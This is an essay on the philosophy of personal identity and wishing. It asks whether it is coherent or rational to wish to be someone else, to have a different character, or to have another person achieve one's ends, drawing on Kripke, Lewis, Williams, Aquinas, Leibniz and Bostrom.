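# Wishing that a future person with different values and character would carry out one's ends

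## What exactly is being wished for?

People wish to be braver or calmer, or to be somebody else altogether, and sometimes they wish that a person quite unlike them would do what they cannot bring themselves to do. Such wishes come up in ethics, the theory of rational choice, and the study of personal identity, which asks what makes someone the same person over time. On AskPhilosophers (2009), a website where academic philosophers answer questions from the public, a reader asked whether it is irrational to desire, or to regard as beneficial, something that would in effect turn one into a different person. The reader gave the example of an admirer of the footballer David Beckham who says "I wish I were just like David Beckham", and suspected that the wish is incoherent if taken literally.

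The question mixes several issues. Calling a wish incoherent is different from calling it irrational. Wanting to be just like Beckham also differs from wanting to be Beckham, and an argument against one of these wishes may not apply to the other.

### The basic terms

Numerical identity is being one and the same individual, while qualitative similarity is having the same properties, which two individuals can do. The textbook *Introducing Philosophy* gives an example of each. The man you bump into in the street is numerically identical with Fred from your third-grade class, because they are one person. Two new dimes are qualitatively similar, because they have just about the same characteristics, but they are still two dimes. Qualitative similarity comes in degrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity* gives the example of a poodle and a Great Dane, which share the property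 of being a dog and whatever goes with it. Two poodles very likely share more. Numerical identity has no degrees, since it holds only between a thing and itself.

One individual can also change over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity Over Time* (2005) gives the example of a pan that is cold at one time and hot at another but is the same pan throughout. Likewise, a shy boy who grows into a loud man is still the same individual.

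Beckham's admirer says "just like", which expresses similarity, and most of what he wants is easy to describe that way. Another player can have the same free kick and haircut as Beckham, but not Beckham's own childhood. The more the admirer includes in "just like", such as Beckham's parents and past, the closer he comes to wishing for numerical identity, perhaps without noticing.

The phrase "a different person" is also ambiguous. Eric Olson points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* that when we say a man has become a different person after some upheaval, we mean that he has become a different sort of person. He still exists, since otherwise there would be nobody who had changed. Olson separates the question of whether someone continues to exist from the question of which properties define him as the person he is. The defining properties may be ones he could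 have lacked. *What makes me the person I am* gives the example of an artist, who may count being an artist among the things that define him although he might never have become one. So a wish for something that would "make one a different person" may ask only for a large change in someone who lives through it.

An end is something a person aims at. It can be a state of affairs, such as a football supporter's club winning the league, or an activity, such as playing football for its own sake. Aristotle begins the *Nicomachean Ethics* by saying that every action seems to aim at some good, and he counts some activities as ends.

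Values are the lasting commitments by which someone judges some ends better than others. A nurse acts on her values when she turns down a better-paid office job because she thinks looking after patients matters more than money. A disposition is a tendency to act, feel or choose in a certain way in given circumstances, such as going quiet when somebody shouts. People often have dispositions that conflict with their own values. For example, a father may believe in patience but lose his temper at every bedtime. Character is the combination of a person's settled values and dispositions, roughly what friends describe when they call someone generous but easy to bully.

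### One sentence, several wishes

Suppose an official in a ministry of justice has worked for ten years to close a brutal prison. She has drafted the order and knows which colleagues are blocking it. To get past them, someone would have to threaten two careers, leak a private letter and mislead a committee. She is timid and backs down when anyone raises their voice. She also believes that colleagues deserve honesty even when they are wrong. She says she wishes a ruthless person would finish her reform, and that she wishes she were that person.

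It is not obvious what would satisfy the reformer. In an interview on the podcast Elucidations, the philosopher Agnes Callard describes a man who is desperate to get to New York and runs to catch a train. He gets on at the last moment, and as the train pulls out he hears that it is going to Chicago. Callard says that before we can decide whether he satisfied his desire, we must ask which desire we mean, because he wanted both to reach New York and to catch the train at the platform. We also need to ask which desire the reformer's remark expresses.

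She may wish that she were a particular man, the finance minister, who has never lost a fight in cabinet. This is the identity wish. It concerns numerical identity, since she wants to be that very individual, not just resemble him. But the finance minister already exists and has never taken an interest in the prison. If she were he, and he were otherwise exactly as he is, the prison would stay open. A reformer who expresses this wish and cares about her reform must want something more, or something else.

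Often the speaker means something else. In 2006, AskPhilosophers received a question about a Beatle's remark that he might easily have been someone else. Burnham (2006) found at least three more modest thoughts that the remark could express: that his life had depended on small accidents, that he had done nothing to deserve his luck, or that he could imagine himself in another's place. Jyl Gentzler, answering the same question, gave an example from her own family. Her daughter had once demanded to know why she had ever got involved with the girl's father, and Gentzler replied that otherwise the girl would not have existed. Gentzler found it barely coherent to suppose that the girl would instead have been someone else. The girl could have had different interests or a different face, but she would still have been the same person.

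The reformer may mean that she should remain herself but have a different character. This is a common wish, which we can call the character wish. Knobe (2024) retells a standard case in which Sandra, who is addicted to heroin, desperately wants another hit and wishes that she did not want it. She wants to go on living as herself, without the craving. In Knobe's reversed version, Sandra has a visceral aversion to heroin and wishes she could lose it, because her friends use the drug and she would like to fit in. The wish has the same form in both versions, so we cannot tell from its form whether the change would be an improvement.

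How much the reformer is wishing for depends on what she would change. She might want to keep all her present values and only have steadier nerves, so that she could face a shouting colleague and still refuse to lie to him. Or she might want to stop caring about honesty towards colleagues, which is a change of values. Becoming ruthless probably requires both changes, and if she lost her scruple about honesty, she might lose others too, including her horror at what goes on in the prison.

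Finally, she may want somebody to close the prison and not mind whether it is her later self, a successor or a stranger. This is the outcome wish, and it can come true after her death. *Posthumous Harm and Changing Desires* (2024) discusses the principle that an event harms a person if it makes false something she wants to be true. Some philosophers use this principle to argue that events after a person's death can harm her by frustrating desires she had while alive. The outcome wish needs only the more modest claim that a person can have desires about a time when she is gone, which one can accept while doubting that such events harm her.

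The three wishes do not always come true together. If she wakes up ruthless but has lost interest in prisons, she has the character she asked for and the prison stays open. If she dies and a stranger who has never heard of her later closes the prison, only her outcome wish comes true. And if she would feel cheated by the stranger's success because she wanted to close the prison herself, then her end always included her own part in the work.

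Her beliefs also matter. She asks for a ruthless person because she thinks nobody else could get the order through. If she learned that a patient negotiator could do it by honest means, she might well stop wishing for ruthlessness and keep the rest of her wish. Her case fits a more general claim in Blumberg's *Counterfactual Attitudes and the Relational Analysis*, which argues from the behaviour of the verb "wish" that the content of a person's wish is intimately related to the content of her beliefs.

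### What could be wrong with wishing it

The AskPhilosophers reader suspects that the wish is incoherent in its content, meaning that the thing wished for could not be so. A wish to find the largest whole number has this fault, whoever has it and for whatever reason. The wisher may still be rational. Aristotle held that nobody can choose the impossible, and that a man who claimed to would seem silly, but that it makes sense to wish for it. His example was immortality, which is beyond human reach but not plainly contradictory, so it may not cover finding the largest number or being Beckham. Theories of wishing also have to account for wishes that nothing could satisfy. In *Careful What You Wish*, Beverley objects that one formal account of wishing makes false predictions about reports of such wishes.

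A wish for something possible may still conflict with the wisher's other beliefs and desires. Hubin (1991) calls a desire intrinsically irrational if its irrationality depends on no contingent fact about the person who has it, and he allows that there may be no such desires. A desire that is irrational only because of other beliefs or desires the person happens to have is not intrinsically irrational. Conflict could make a wish irrational only in this second, person-relative way. The reformer, for example, wants someone to mislead a committee but also believes that colleagues deserve honesty. A colleague without her scruples could have the same wish without any conflict. A conflict also doesn't show which of the conflicting attitudes is at fault. Sandra's wish to be free of heroin conflicts with her craving for it, and Knobe reports that many people regard the craving as no part of her true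 self.

Another complaint is that acting on the wish would be irrational. A wish is a favourable attitude, which one can have towards things wholly outside one's control; Aristotle mentions the spectator who wishes that a certain athlete would win. He defined choice more narrowly, as deliberate desire of things in our own power, and held that we wish for the end but deliberate about the means and choose them. The reformer could hold her wish for years without doing anything foolish. Once she looks for means, perhaps by practising harshness on her junior staff or by handing her files to a political fixer who may sell them, her conduct has to meet the standard of instrumental rationality, which requires taking suitable means to one's ends, whatever they are. A wish can pass every earlier test and still be pursued irrationally, as when a man sensibly wishes for more courage but foolishly drinks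 to get it.

The table sets the three wishes against the three charges.

| What the reformer wishes | Is the content impossible? | Does it conflict with her other attitudes? | Would acting on it be irrational? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity wish: that she were another individual | Disputed | Disputed: can she want, for her own sake, a life that someone else leads? | Little disputed if the content is impossible, since no means could lead to it |
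| Character wish: that she remain herself with other values and dispositions | Not disputed for small changes; disputed for drastic ones | Disputed: her present values may condemn the ones she asks for | Disputed: her old and new values may give opposite verdicts |
| Outcome wish: that somebody bring about her end | Not disputed, unless the end includes her own part in the work | Disputed: she may want the result and abhor the methods | Disputed: an agent with other values may not keep to her end |

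The entry for drastic changes of character depends on how much change a person can survive, and theories of personal identity differ about that. If the reformer could not survive becoming ruthless, the ruthless official who closed the prison would be somebody else, and at most her outcome wish would have been fulfilled. People can disagree about how to act even when survival is not in doubt. The blog post *Choosing for Changing Selves I* discusses a person who is deciding whether to become a parent and expects parenthood to change his values. His present values may favour staying childless, while the values he would have as a parent favour having the child.

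Impossibility is a serious problem mainly for the identity wish, and even there the thought behind the wish is hard to give up. In 2015, an AskPhilosophers reader wrote about people who wish they had been born in 1950. The reader could find nothing to link the person making the wish with the extra person born that year in the imagined history. Maitzen (2015) replied that the answer depends on whether the time of one's birth and one's parentage are essential to being the person one is. Williams, in *Problems of the Self*, called "I might have been somebody else" a very primitive and very real thought. He agreed that he could imagine being Napoleon, but denied that he could understand what it would be for him to have been Napoleon. On his account, this kind of imagining is like acting a part. It involves two people, the imaginer and Napoleon, and doesn't show that the imaginer could have been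 Napoleon.

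## Does "I wish I were someone else" contradict itself?

The case against the identity wish starts from the thesis that if x and y are one individual, they could not have been two. Kripke (1971), in *Identity and necessity*, defended this thesis when most philosophers assumed that some identities are contingent, meaning that they hold but might not have held. The proof begins with the premise that everything is necessarily identical with itself, so x is necessarily identical with x. If y is x, then whatever holds of x holds of y, so y is also necessarily identical with x. Maunu, in *On a Misguided Argument for the Necessity of Identity*, objects to the way people often state this proof, but corrects it and keeps the conclusion.

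It matters how a sentence picks out individuals. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) gives the example of "Cicero" and "Tully", two names for the same man. If each name picks out that man in every possible situation, then "Cicero is Tully" is true in all of them. "The captain" works differently, because another player could have had the job. Unlike "I wish I were Beckham", which uses a name, "I wish I were the captain" expresses a wish for an office the speaker might have held, so it isn't puzzling.

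Kripke's thesis is about things that are identical, and the admirer and Beckham are not. So the argument also needs the claim that individuals who are two could not have been one. Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, argues for it with the case of Heimson, a madman who believes that he is the philosopher David Hume. Suppose that in some possible world Heimson and Hume were one man. From the standpoint of that world, the difference between them in our world would be a difference between Hume and Hume, which is absurd. (This assumes that our world counts as possible from the standpoint of the other one, as it does in the usual logic of necessity.) The whole argument then runs:

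1. Individuals who are two are two in every possible situation in which they exist.
2. The admirer and Beckham are two.
3. So there is no possible situation in which the admirer is Beckham.
4. What the admirer wishes for is a situation in which he is Beckham.
5. So his wish has no possible object.

A person can hope for something impossible without contradicting himself. Suppose a man wakes in hospital without his memory, hears that a famous footballer has gone missing, and hopes that he is that footballer. If he isn't, then what he hopes for is impossible. But he hasn't contradicted himself, because he couldn't have discovered this just by thinking about it. This defence is weaker for the admirer, who knows that he isn't Beckham.

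Aristotle remarked that we can wish for the impossible but cannot choose it. So as long as the admirer only wishes to be Beckham, he needn't think there is any way to become him. Step 5 therefore doesn't show that nobody can have the wish, or that whoever has it is confused.

Even with Aristotle's remark, it is hard to say what the admirer is wishing for. Many philosophers hold that the content of a belief or desire is a proposition, and Lewis takes a proposition to be the set of possible worlds in which it is true. The admirer isn't Beckham or Napoleon in any possible world, so the wish to be Beckham and the wish to be Napoleon have the same content, the empty set. Yet a man can easily want to be Beckham without wanting to be Napoleon. To tell the two wishes apart, we have to look again at step 4.

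### Imagining being Napoleon

The wish is appealing partly because it is so easy to imagine it coming true. If I can imagine being Napoleon, and imagining something is evidence that it is possible, then perhaps I could have been Napoleon, and step 3 is false. Williams refused to draw this conclusion. Ninan reconstructs his reasons in *Imagination and the Self*, a survey with the same title as Williams's essay.

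When I imagine being Napoleon, I take on his life and drop my own, including my body, memories and origins. I don't imagine that some freak of history links his life with mine. If I am still present in the imagined scene, then "I" must stand for something that doesn't need my body, memories or origins, a bare consciousness of the kind people associate with Descartes. Williams objected that nothing would distinguish one such consciousness from another, so we could no longer say what would be missing from the universe without me.

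Williams preferred the acting account, on which the imaginer pictures the desolation at Austerlitz as Napoleon would see it, with a vague sense of being short and wearing a cockaded hat. Similarly, the admirer in his daydream sees the wall of defenders and the ball at his feet, and nothing in the scene represents the admirer himself. If Williams is right, the daydream is no evidence against step 3, because it isn't about the admirer being Beckham. In *Self to Self*, Velleman (2009) credits Williams with uncovering a common confusion about which thoughts involve the metaphysics of personal identity.

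Ninan finds two weaknesses in this account. First, if people are bare consciousnesses, then Napoleon is one too, and my consciousness in his body would still not be Napoleon. Williams's objection therefore counts against my having Napoleon's body and history, but not against my being Napoleon. Second, the comparison with acting doesn't explain what the actor is pretending. If he is pretending only that Napoleon is gazing at Austerlitz, one can imagine that from the outside, as a painter might, without imagining being Napoleon.

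The second weakness matters more for wishes than for daydreams. If the admirer wished only that Beckham would score from the free kick, any supporter could share that wish, including one who would hate to be a footballer.

The Gifford lecture *Some Reluctant Concessions* answers two philosophers, J. A. Brook and Don Locke, on the Napoleon example. The lecturer agrees with both that imagining being Napoleon is easy, and that it differs from imagining that I, this person, am Napoleon. He also agrees that nobody could be anyone but himself, but he disagrees with what they add. Brook had argued that to imagine a future King of China as myself, I must suppose some link between us besides identity, such as memory or bodily continuity, because otherwise there would be no difference between that king's being me and his not being me. The lecturer replies that being oneself is ultimate and needs no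 further link. He says a cobbler can imagine that he has really become the prince, with everything about him changed, and that this has happened to him. The lecturer also finds it conceivable that he himself could be reincarnated with no memory of his present life.

This reply would give the admirer something possible to wish for, since he could want Beckham's body, skill and career while remaining himself. But that would be a wish to have everything Beckham has, which is less than a wish to be Beckham. The reply also depends on a self that could survive the loss of everything else about a person, which Williams found unintelligible. The lecturer appeals to each person's awareness of being himself. That awareness may convince me that I exist now, but it is harder to see how it could settle whether the prince would be me or someone new in the cobbler's place.

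### Lewis's pairs

Lewis changes step 4 by giving desires a different kind of content. Some desires are about the whole world. If I want mankind to inhabit at least five planets some day, then either everyone in a given world gets what I want or nobody does, so a set of worlds represents my desire well enough. Wanting to be healthy is different, because any ordinary world has both healthy and sick people, and I want to be among the healthy ones.

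Lewis's example of the two gods is meant to show that even a fully detailed description of the world would not capture the wish to be someone else. One god lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna. The other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Each knows every fact about their world, yet neither knows which of the two he is. They also like the world exactly as it is and don't much care which of them they are. If one of them came to want to be the god with the manna, he would want something more, but there is no further fact about the world for him to want. Lewis calls the content of such a desire *de se*, meaning that it concerns the thinker as "I".

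So Lewis takes the content of a desire to be a property that the person wants to have. We can represent a property as a set of centred worlds, which are pairs (w, x) where w is a possible world and x, the centre, is an individual in it. Lewis found nearly the same idea in W. V. Quine, whose example was a cat that is running from a dog and wants to get onto a roof. The content of the cat's desire is the set of centred worlds in which the cat at the centre is on a roof. A world with many similar cats may have one safe on a roof and another in a dog's jaws, so the running cat neither wants nor fears that world as such.

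The two accounts give the admirer's wish different contents:

- as a set of worlds: {w : the admirer is Beckham in w}, which is empty
- as a set of pairs: {(w, x) : x is Beckham in w}, which is not empty

The second set has at least one member, the pair of the actual world and Beckham. The content of the wish to be Napoleon is a different set of pairs, so the two wishes no longer have the same content. Lewis makes the same point by supposing that he might want to be a poached egg, an ordinary one that neither walks nor talks. He takes it that there is no world in which he is a poached egg, but many things have the property of being a poached egg, so the property he wants is possible.

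Nolan (2005) argues in *Selfless Desires* that the account misrepresents many desires that rank outcomes in which the person with the desire does not exist. Jason Turner gives the example of Sadsack, who desires not to exist. Nothing has the property of not existing, so no pair satisfies his desire, even though many worlds do not contain him. Someone who wishes that a better person had been born in his place may have a desire of this kind. The wish to be Beckham does not raise this problem, because Beckham exists.

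### Beckham already has what the admirer wants

The content of the admirer's wish is consistent because Beckham has the property of being Beckham. But the same fact raises an objection, since Beckham has had that property all his life and this has not helped the admirer. The table compares the admirer's wish with two others.

| The wish | Pairs that satisfy it | Does any have Beckham at the centre? | Does any have the admirer at the centre? |
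|---|---|---|---|
| To be Beckham | x is Beckham in w | Yes | No, by step 3 |
| To take free kicks as well as Beckham does | x is that good in w | Yes | Yes |
| That Beckham's club win the league | the club wins in w, whoever x is | Yes | Yes |

A wish for a property comes true when the wisher gets the property, and in the first row that cannot happen. Lewis accepts the parallel point about Heimson, who he thinks could not possibly have the property of being Hume. This is no problem for a mad belief, which is simply false. But the contradiction argument was that the wish could not come true for the wisher, and on Lewis's account it still can't. Lewis explains how someone can have the wish and what distinguishes it from other wishes, but not what it would be for the admirer to get what he wishes for.

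The philosopher John Perry, from whom Lewis takes the Heimson case, gives every belief two objects, and Lewis thinks desires could be treated the same way. The admirer's wish would then have one object that he shares with everyone else who wants to be Beckham, and another that consists of the admirer himself and the property of being Beckham. Only the first is possible. Lewis grants that Perry's scheme works as well as his own, but prefers his because it is simpler. I think Perry's scheme has an advantage for wishes, because it includes the impossible object as well as the possible one.

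Ninan discusses François Recanati's way of avoiding the impossible part when the attitude is imagination. Recanati accepts that the content of my imagining is the property of being Napoleon, but he ascribes that property to Napoleon rather than to me. My imagining is then evidence only that Napoleon could have been Napoleon. Ninan asks why an imagining, which is neither true nor false, should need to be assessed against any individual. The proposal would fare worse with wishes. We would assess the admirer's wish to be Beckham against Beckham, who is Beckham, so the wish would already have come true.

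Ninan also sketches a more permissive view, on which "I could have been Napoleon" is true if at least one of the centred worlds that count as possible for me has Napoleon at its centre. This doesn't require anyone to be identical with anyone else, so it is consistent with step 3. On this view, the admirer would be wishing for something possible.

Some wishes mention the wisher twice. Ninan's example, adapted from the linguist George Lakoff, is "I imagined that I was Brigitte Bardot and that I kissed me." The admirer might likewise wish that he were Beckham and that Beckham were signing a shirt for him, the boy at the barrier. A single set of pairs can include the boy only if we describe him from the outside, but he could have the wish even if he had forgotten his own name. Ninan solves this problem for imagining by using two centres. The content assigns a set of further pairs to a pair that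 fits what the person believes about himself. Here it would assign to a pair centred on the boy all the pairs in which the person at the centre is Beckham and is signing a shirt for that boy. Ninan notes that David Chalmers has suggested a similar treatment of wishes such as "I wish I were two inches taller than I am." The two centres make the content clear, but Ninan leaves open what such imaginings tell us about possibility.

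Such imaginings may tell us very little about whether one person could be another. In *Imagining Being Someone Else and Personal Identity*, Sauchelli doubts that people can really take up a radically different point of view, and cites work on how hard it is to empathise with schizophrenic patients. He suggests that even if they can, nothing in the mental images makes the person in them me. I have only stipulated that he is, and stipulating it is no evidence that it is possible. The admirer's daydream of being Beckham would look exactly the same if he had decided that it was about Beckham alone.

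### Could I have been another person?

Glazier gives the most determined defence of the possibility in *Being someone else*. He accepts that distinct individuals are necessarily distinct, but he thinks "I am Fred" can also be read in a way that doesn't identify two individuals and means something closer to seeing the world through Fred's eyes. He calls the view that I might have been someone else in this sense contingentism. Philosophers such as L. A. Paul, who describe some choices as replacing one's present self with a new one, also need contingentism if they mean the replacement literally.

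Glazier argues that when I say I could have been Fred, I mean more than that I could have been in Fred's situation. Glazier's example is a symmetrical universe in which I face an exact double across the axis. The double and I have all the same qualities, and our situations match in every respect. I can still think that I might have been him, so the thought must concern something other than qualities and situation.

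He doesn't think centred worlds are enough to establish the possibility. Anyone can pair worlds with individuals and define a sense of "possible" in terms of those pairs, but a sceptic can accept the definition and deny that it describes any real way for things to be. This is also a fair worry about the more generous view that Ninan sketches.

Glazier's own argument relies on perspectives, where a person's perspective is how the world is from where they stand, whatever they believe about it. A small town in North Carolina is far away from the perspective of Edward Snowden in Moscow, even if Snowden has never heard of the town. Glazier holds that a perspective includes first-personal facts, so from Fred's perspective, I am Fred. The facts always agree with my own perspective, and this seems to be no accident, since I wake up every morning as the same person. In one sense, then, I could not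 have been Fred. But Glazier also holds that if the world is a certain way from someone's perspective, it is possible for it to be that way, so in another sense I could have been Fred. He compares this to the laws of nature, which many philosophers regard as necessary in one sense and contingent in another.

Glazier claims only that contingentism is not absurd, and he concedes that his principle is not obviously true. I doubt that it gives the admirer what he wants. From Beckham's perspective, "I am Beckham" is already true, and the principle lets us infer a possibility from this without changing anything in Beckham's life or the admirer's. Glazier also mentions a complication due to Gottlob Frege, who held that each person is presented to himself in a special way in which he is presented to nobody else. If "I" carries that special sense, the argument shows only that "I" as Beckham thinks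 it could be Beckham, and the admirer still learns nothing about a possibility for himself.

So it is at best contested whether the literal wish is for something possible. Someone who accepts Glazier's principle and does not tie "I" to Frege's special sense can say that it is. Someone who rejects the principle can still use Lewis's account to explain how a person can have the wish, but must admit that it could never come true for that person. Even if the wish is for something possible, it is a further question whether the person could want it for his own sake.

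None of this affects the wish to be just like Beckham. Even the perfect doubles in Glazier's universe are two individuals, so the argument from the necessity of identity doesn't rule out likeness. Most admirers want much less than perfect likeness. Age and bad knees will probably keep a man of forty from ever taking free kicks like Beckham's, but his wish to do so doesn't contradict itself.

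## If I became someone else, could I want it for my own sake?

Suppose the admirer could somehow become somebody else. According to an old argument, he still could not want this for his own sake, because he would not be there to enjoy it. In the first person, the argument runs:

1. Whatever I want for my own sake, I want as something good for me.
2. A thing can be good for me only if I exist to have it.
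3. If I became someone else, I would no longer exist.
4. So nothing that the new person had would be good for me.
5. So I cannot want to become someone else for my own sake.

Premise 3 is true only if "become someone else" is meant literally, not in the everyday sense of changing a great deal. The "cannot" in the conclusion is too strong, because a man who wrongly believes that he would survive the change can want it for his own sake, just as he can want a drink that he doesn't know is poisoned. So the argument is best read as claiming that anyone who accepts the premises has no self-interested reason to want to become someone else.

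### Aristotle, Aquinas and Leibniz

Aristotle's version comes in the ninth book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, where he explains that a good man treats a friend as he treats himself, and that he wishes himself good things and wishes to go on living. Nobody, Aristotle adds, would choose to "possess the whole world if he has first to become some one else", in W. D. Ross's translation. Another translation, *A man’s relation to his friend like his relation to himself*, has "all that is good" instead of "the whole world", which makes better sense of Aristotle's aside that God already possesses the good. He probably means that if a man were content for anyone at all to have every good thing, he would have nothing left to wish for, since God has them all. Beckham's admirer was in the same position, because Beckham already existed.

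Aristotle identifies a man with the part of him that thinks, or with that part more than any other. A man could therefore lose his looks and his money and still be the one who benefits. Aristotle doesn't say how much the man's thinking could change before he became someone else. His claim that no one would choose to have everything if he had to become someone else is also too sweeping. A few lines later he describes people who have done terrible things, who hate life and sometimes destroy themselves, and some of them would surely accept the bargain. The claim fits a good man with nothing to repent of, but others are more likely to wish they were somebody else.

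Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, used the argument to decide whether the devil sinned by wanting to be God's equal. In the *Summa Theologiae*, under the heading *Whether the devil desired to be as God*, he answers that the devil cannot have wanted full equality, since the devil knew it was impossible and no passion clouded his judgement. Even if it had been possible, the devil would not have wanted it, because everything naturally desires to preserve its own nature, and a creature that rose to a higher nature would lose the one it had. In the same way, Aquinas says, an ass doesn't desire to be a horse, because it would cease to be itself.

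Aquinas also explains why people are tempted to think they could want a higher nature for themselves. A man can improve in what Aquinas calls accidentals, the features that a thing can gain or lose while it goes on existing. If he becomes richer or more learned, he is still there to enjoy it. Because he has wanted many improvements of this sort, he imagines that a higher nature would be another. The admirer may slide in the same way from wanting Beckham's free kick to wanting to be Beckham. Courage is also an accidental, so the argument does not rule out the reformer's wish to be braver.

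However, the ass and the horse differ in nature, while the admirer and Beckham are both human. Aquinas gives a version that fits them better, because it doesn't depend on ranking natures, in *Quaestiones Disputatae de Malo*, where he cites Aristotle's ninth book. He writes that everyone desires what is good for himself, but if a man is going to become someone else, he does not now care what happens to that other person.

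In the same work, Aquinas allows an exception to the premise that a thing can be good for me only if I exist to have it. People can want to stop existing in order to be free of misery. He compares a desire to a movement, which has a starting point and an end point. Someone who wants to be rid of something is like the starting point, which need not last, while someone who wants to receive a good is like the end point and has to exist when the good arrives. So a wretched man might want, for his own sake, to become anybody at all, but only as an escape from himself. Beckham's career would not make becoming Beckham any more attractive, because the wretched man would not be the one to have it.

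Leibniz, in *Discourse on metaphysics* (1686), imagines a person who suddenly becomes king of China on condition that he forgets everything he has been. Leibniz says this would in practice be the same as annihilating him and creating a king of China in his place, and he would have no reason to desire it. The case resembles Aristotle's bargain, except that Leibniz thinks the same soul would sit on the throne, because he held that a substance can change completely but never perishes. He was arguing that the immortality that matters to morality and religion must include memory, since only a soul that remembers can deserve reward or punishment, and there would be nothing to desire in endless existence without memory.

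So Aquinas's ass would no longer exist, while Leibniz's king would in one sense still exist but have nothing to look forward to. But Leibniz also holds that memory makes a soul the same person in the moral sense, so a reader who takes "I" to mean this person, rather than this soul, can apply the argument about Aquinas's ass to the king as well.

Pruss (2024) varies the story to show that it is about prudence, not identity. Suppose the new king remembers one trivial thing from the hour before, a fly buzzing around the room. If personal identity depends on a chain of memories, that is enough to make him the same person. But the throne is no more attractive, because he has still lost every memory of the people he loved.

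In Pruss's other variation, the king loses all his memories and receives copies of those of an exact duplicate on another planet. On the memory theory, the original man does not survive, because the new memories are not his. Yet Pruss finds the loss much smaller than in Leibniz's story. He thinks the offer might even be worth taking for a lonely man, or for one with a disease that only the resources of an empire could cure. A defender of the memory theory could reply that our reaction is poor evidence, because we find it hard to feel the difference between real memories and perfect copies. The example of the fly doesn't have this weakness. If the memory theory is right, the person in that example survives but has no reason to want to become what he becomes.

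### Surviving is not enough

Williams turned this thought into a separate requirement in "The Makropulos Case", an essay on whether it would be good to live for ever. The title comes from a play by Karel Čapek about Elina Makropulos, who is 342 years old. An elixir has kept her at the age of 42 for three centuries. She has grown bored and cold, and in the end she refuses another dose. Williams asks what it would take for an endless life to be something I could hope for, and he gives two conditions:

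- The identity condition: the person who lives that life must be me.
- The aims condition: the state in which I survive must be suitably related, as I look forward to it, to the aims I now have in wanting to survive.

A wish can meet the identity condition but fail the aims condition. Suppose the reformer takes a drug that cures her timidity by making her care less about everything. She keeps her body and her memories, so hardly anyone would deny that she has survived. But she wanted to be braver so that she could close the prison, and she no longer has any interest in closing it.

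The failure may be only partial. If the reformer also wanted to sleep better, her new life serves that aim. The aims condition also doesn't require her aims to stay the same. A pianist who is tired of her own taste for showy pieces can look forward to being bored by them, because losing the taste is something she now wants. So Williams's requirement allows many wishes to have a different character, but it counts against those in which the later self is unconnected to the reasons for wishing.

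Williams argued that any life would become unbearably dull if it went on long enough. *When Death Comes Too Late* (2021) reports that most critics reject his argument because it is far from certain that we would run out of things to live for. The critics may be right, but the two conditions do not depend on whether we would get bored. A person who never tired of anything could still ask whether some future life would be hers and whether it would have anything to do with what she wants now.

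### Very long lives and posthuman ones

In 2002, Walter Glannon applied the old argument to long lives, claiming that a lifespan of 200 years or more would be undesirable. On his view, I have a self-interested stake in a later stage of my life only if it is psychologically connected to the present one. Memories must connect that stage to the present, and my present projects and intentions must extend to it. He thought such links could not last 200 years or so. Nick Bostrom answers him in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (2008).

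Bostrom doubts this, since he can easily think of projects that would take him many hundreds of years. He adds that old people often remember their early adulthood quite well, and that better memory would remove the rest of the difficulty. He also points out that Glannon's reasoning would make it undesirable for a small child to grow up, because adults do not remember being small children and small children do not plan decades ahead. Bostrom finds it more plausible that going on living and developing can be better than dying, even if the connections eventually weaken.

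Glannon's conclusion is also stronger than his premises support. If the man who wakes up in my bed two centuries from now has no connection with me, I have no self-interested reason to want him there. But he takes nothing from me, and I still get all the years in which the connections hold. On Glannon's premises, I should be indifferent to the later centuries, and indifference gives me no reason to avoid them.

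Becoming someone else tomorrow is different, because it would cut short a life that may be worth living. Bostrom accepts the old argument, or something close to it, for a case of this kind. Even if Joe Bloggs judges by his own standards that the composer Joseph Haydn has the better life, it doesn't follow that becoming Haydn would be good for Bloggs. He would have to lose all his memories, goals and skills, and Haydn's personality would replace his own. If these are what make him who he is, he could not survive the change.

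Bostrom denies that becoming posthuman has to mean becoming someone else. A posthuman, in his sense, is someone whose healthy lifespan, intellect or emotional capacity far exceeds that of any human now. He thinks the case that the person survives is strongest if the change adds new capacities without destroying old ones, happens gradually, and she freely chooses each step. She should also keep her memories and many of her basic desires and relationships, and the change should fit the story of her life as she sees it. Bostrom doesn't require all of these conditions, and he thinks we should be no stricter about technology than we are about migration or religious conversion.

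He supports this with another argument from growing up. If our standard of identity counts an adult as the same person as the infant she once was, it should also allow posthuman changes that are no more profound. If the standard is stricter, growing up breaks identity too, yet nobody thinks growing up is a misfortune. The argument depends on the comparison being sound, and some posthuman changes might well be more profound than growing up. An infant also has no settled commitments to lose, while an adult may have a marriage or a reform she has not finished.

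Bostrom discusses commitments separately, using the example of Mr Bloggs, who is so devoted to his wife that he would never go against her most central preferences. She very much wants him not to become posthuman. Bostrom concedes that the change might be bad for Mr Bloggs all things considered, even if he would survive it, live longer and understand more. In Williams's terms, the change meets the identity condition but fails the aims condition. Bostrom treats this as a special case, because most people have no commitment that rules out becoming posthuman and could complete most of their projects better with greater powers.

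The example of the growing child also shows that desiring a change is different from regarding it as beneficial, two things the AskPhilosophers reader put side by side. A four-year-old boy who wants to play with his trains forever may have no aim that adult life would serve, but growing up is still good for him, as his parents can see. Williams's aims condition concerns what a person can now look forward to. A change that fails it might still benefit her, provided that she survives the change.

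Nicholas Agar's objection to radical enhancement, in *Humanity's End* (2010), concerns value more than survival. He argues that experiences and ways of living that members of one species rightly value may have no value for members of another. If so, a human being may have no reason to want a life that is excellent for a posthuman. Bostrom had already considered the similar thought that turning into a rhododendron would do a clover no good, since a clover can thrive just as much as a rhododendron can.

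Bostrom replies that a clover has interests only in a metaphorical sense, whereas a person's interests depend partly on what she is actually interested in, or would be under certain conditions. Many of these interests also end when she changes. She has a reason to sleep as long as she needs sleep, but that gives her no reason to refuse to become someone who doesn't need it. Bostrom admits that other interests do give a person reason not to change in ways that would make her lose them, and Mr Bloggs's devotion to his wife may be one of these. Agar's objection is strong to the extent that what human beings value is more like that devotion than like the need for sleep.

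*The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* raises a different difficulty. People who want to become posthuman usually want to be there themselves, which makes sense only if it matters whether one survives, as the intuitive view of personal identity holds. (Derek Parfit, whom the paper cites here, held that identity is not what matters.) But the same people often expect to become posthuman by uploading their minds or replacing parts of their brains. To defend the idea that they could survive this, they say that a person is just a psychological or physical pattern, which is the revisionary view, and on that view survival loses its importance.

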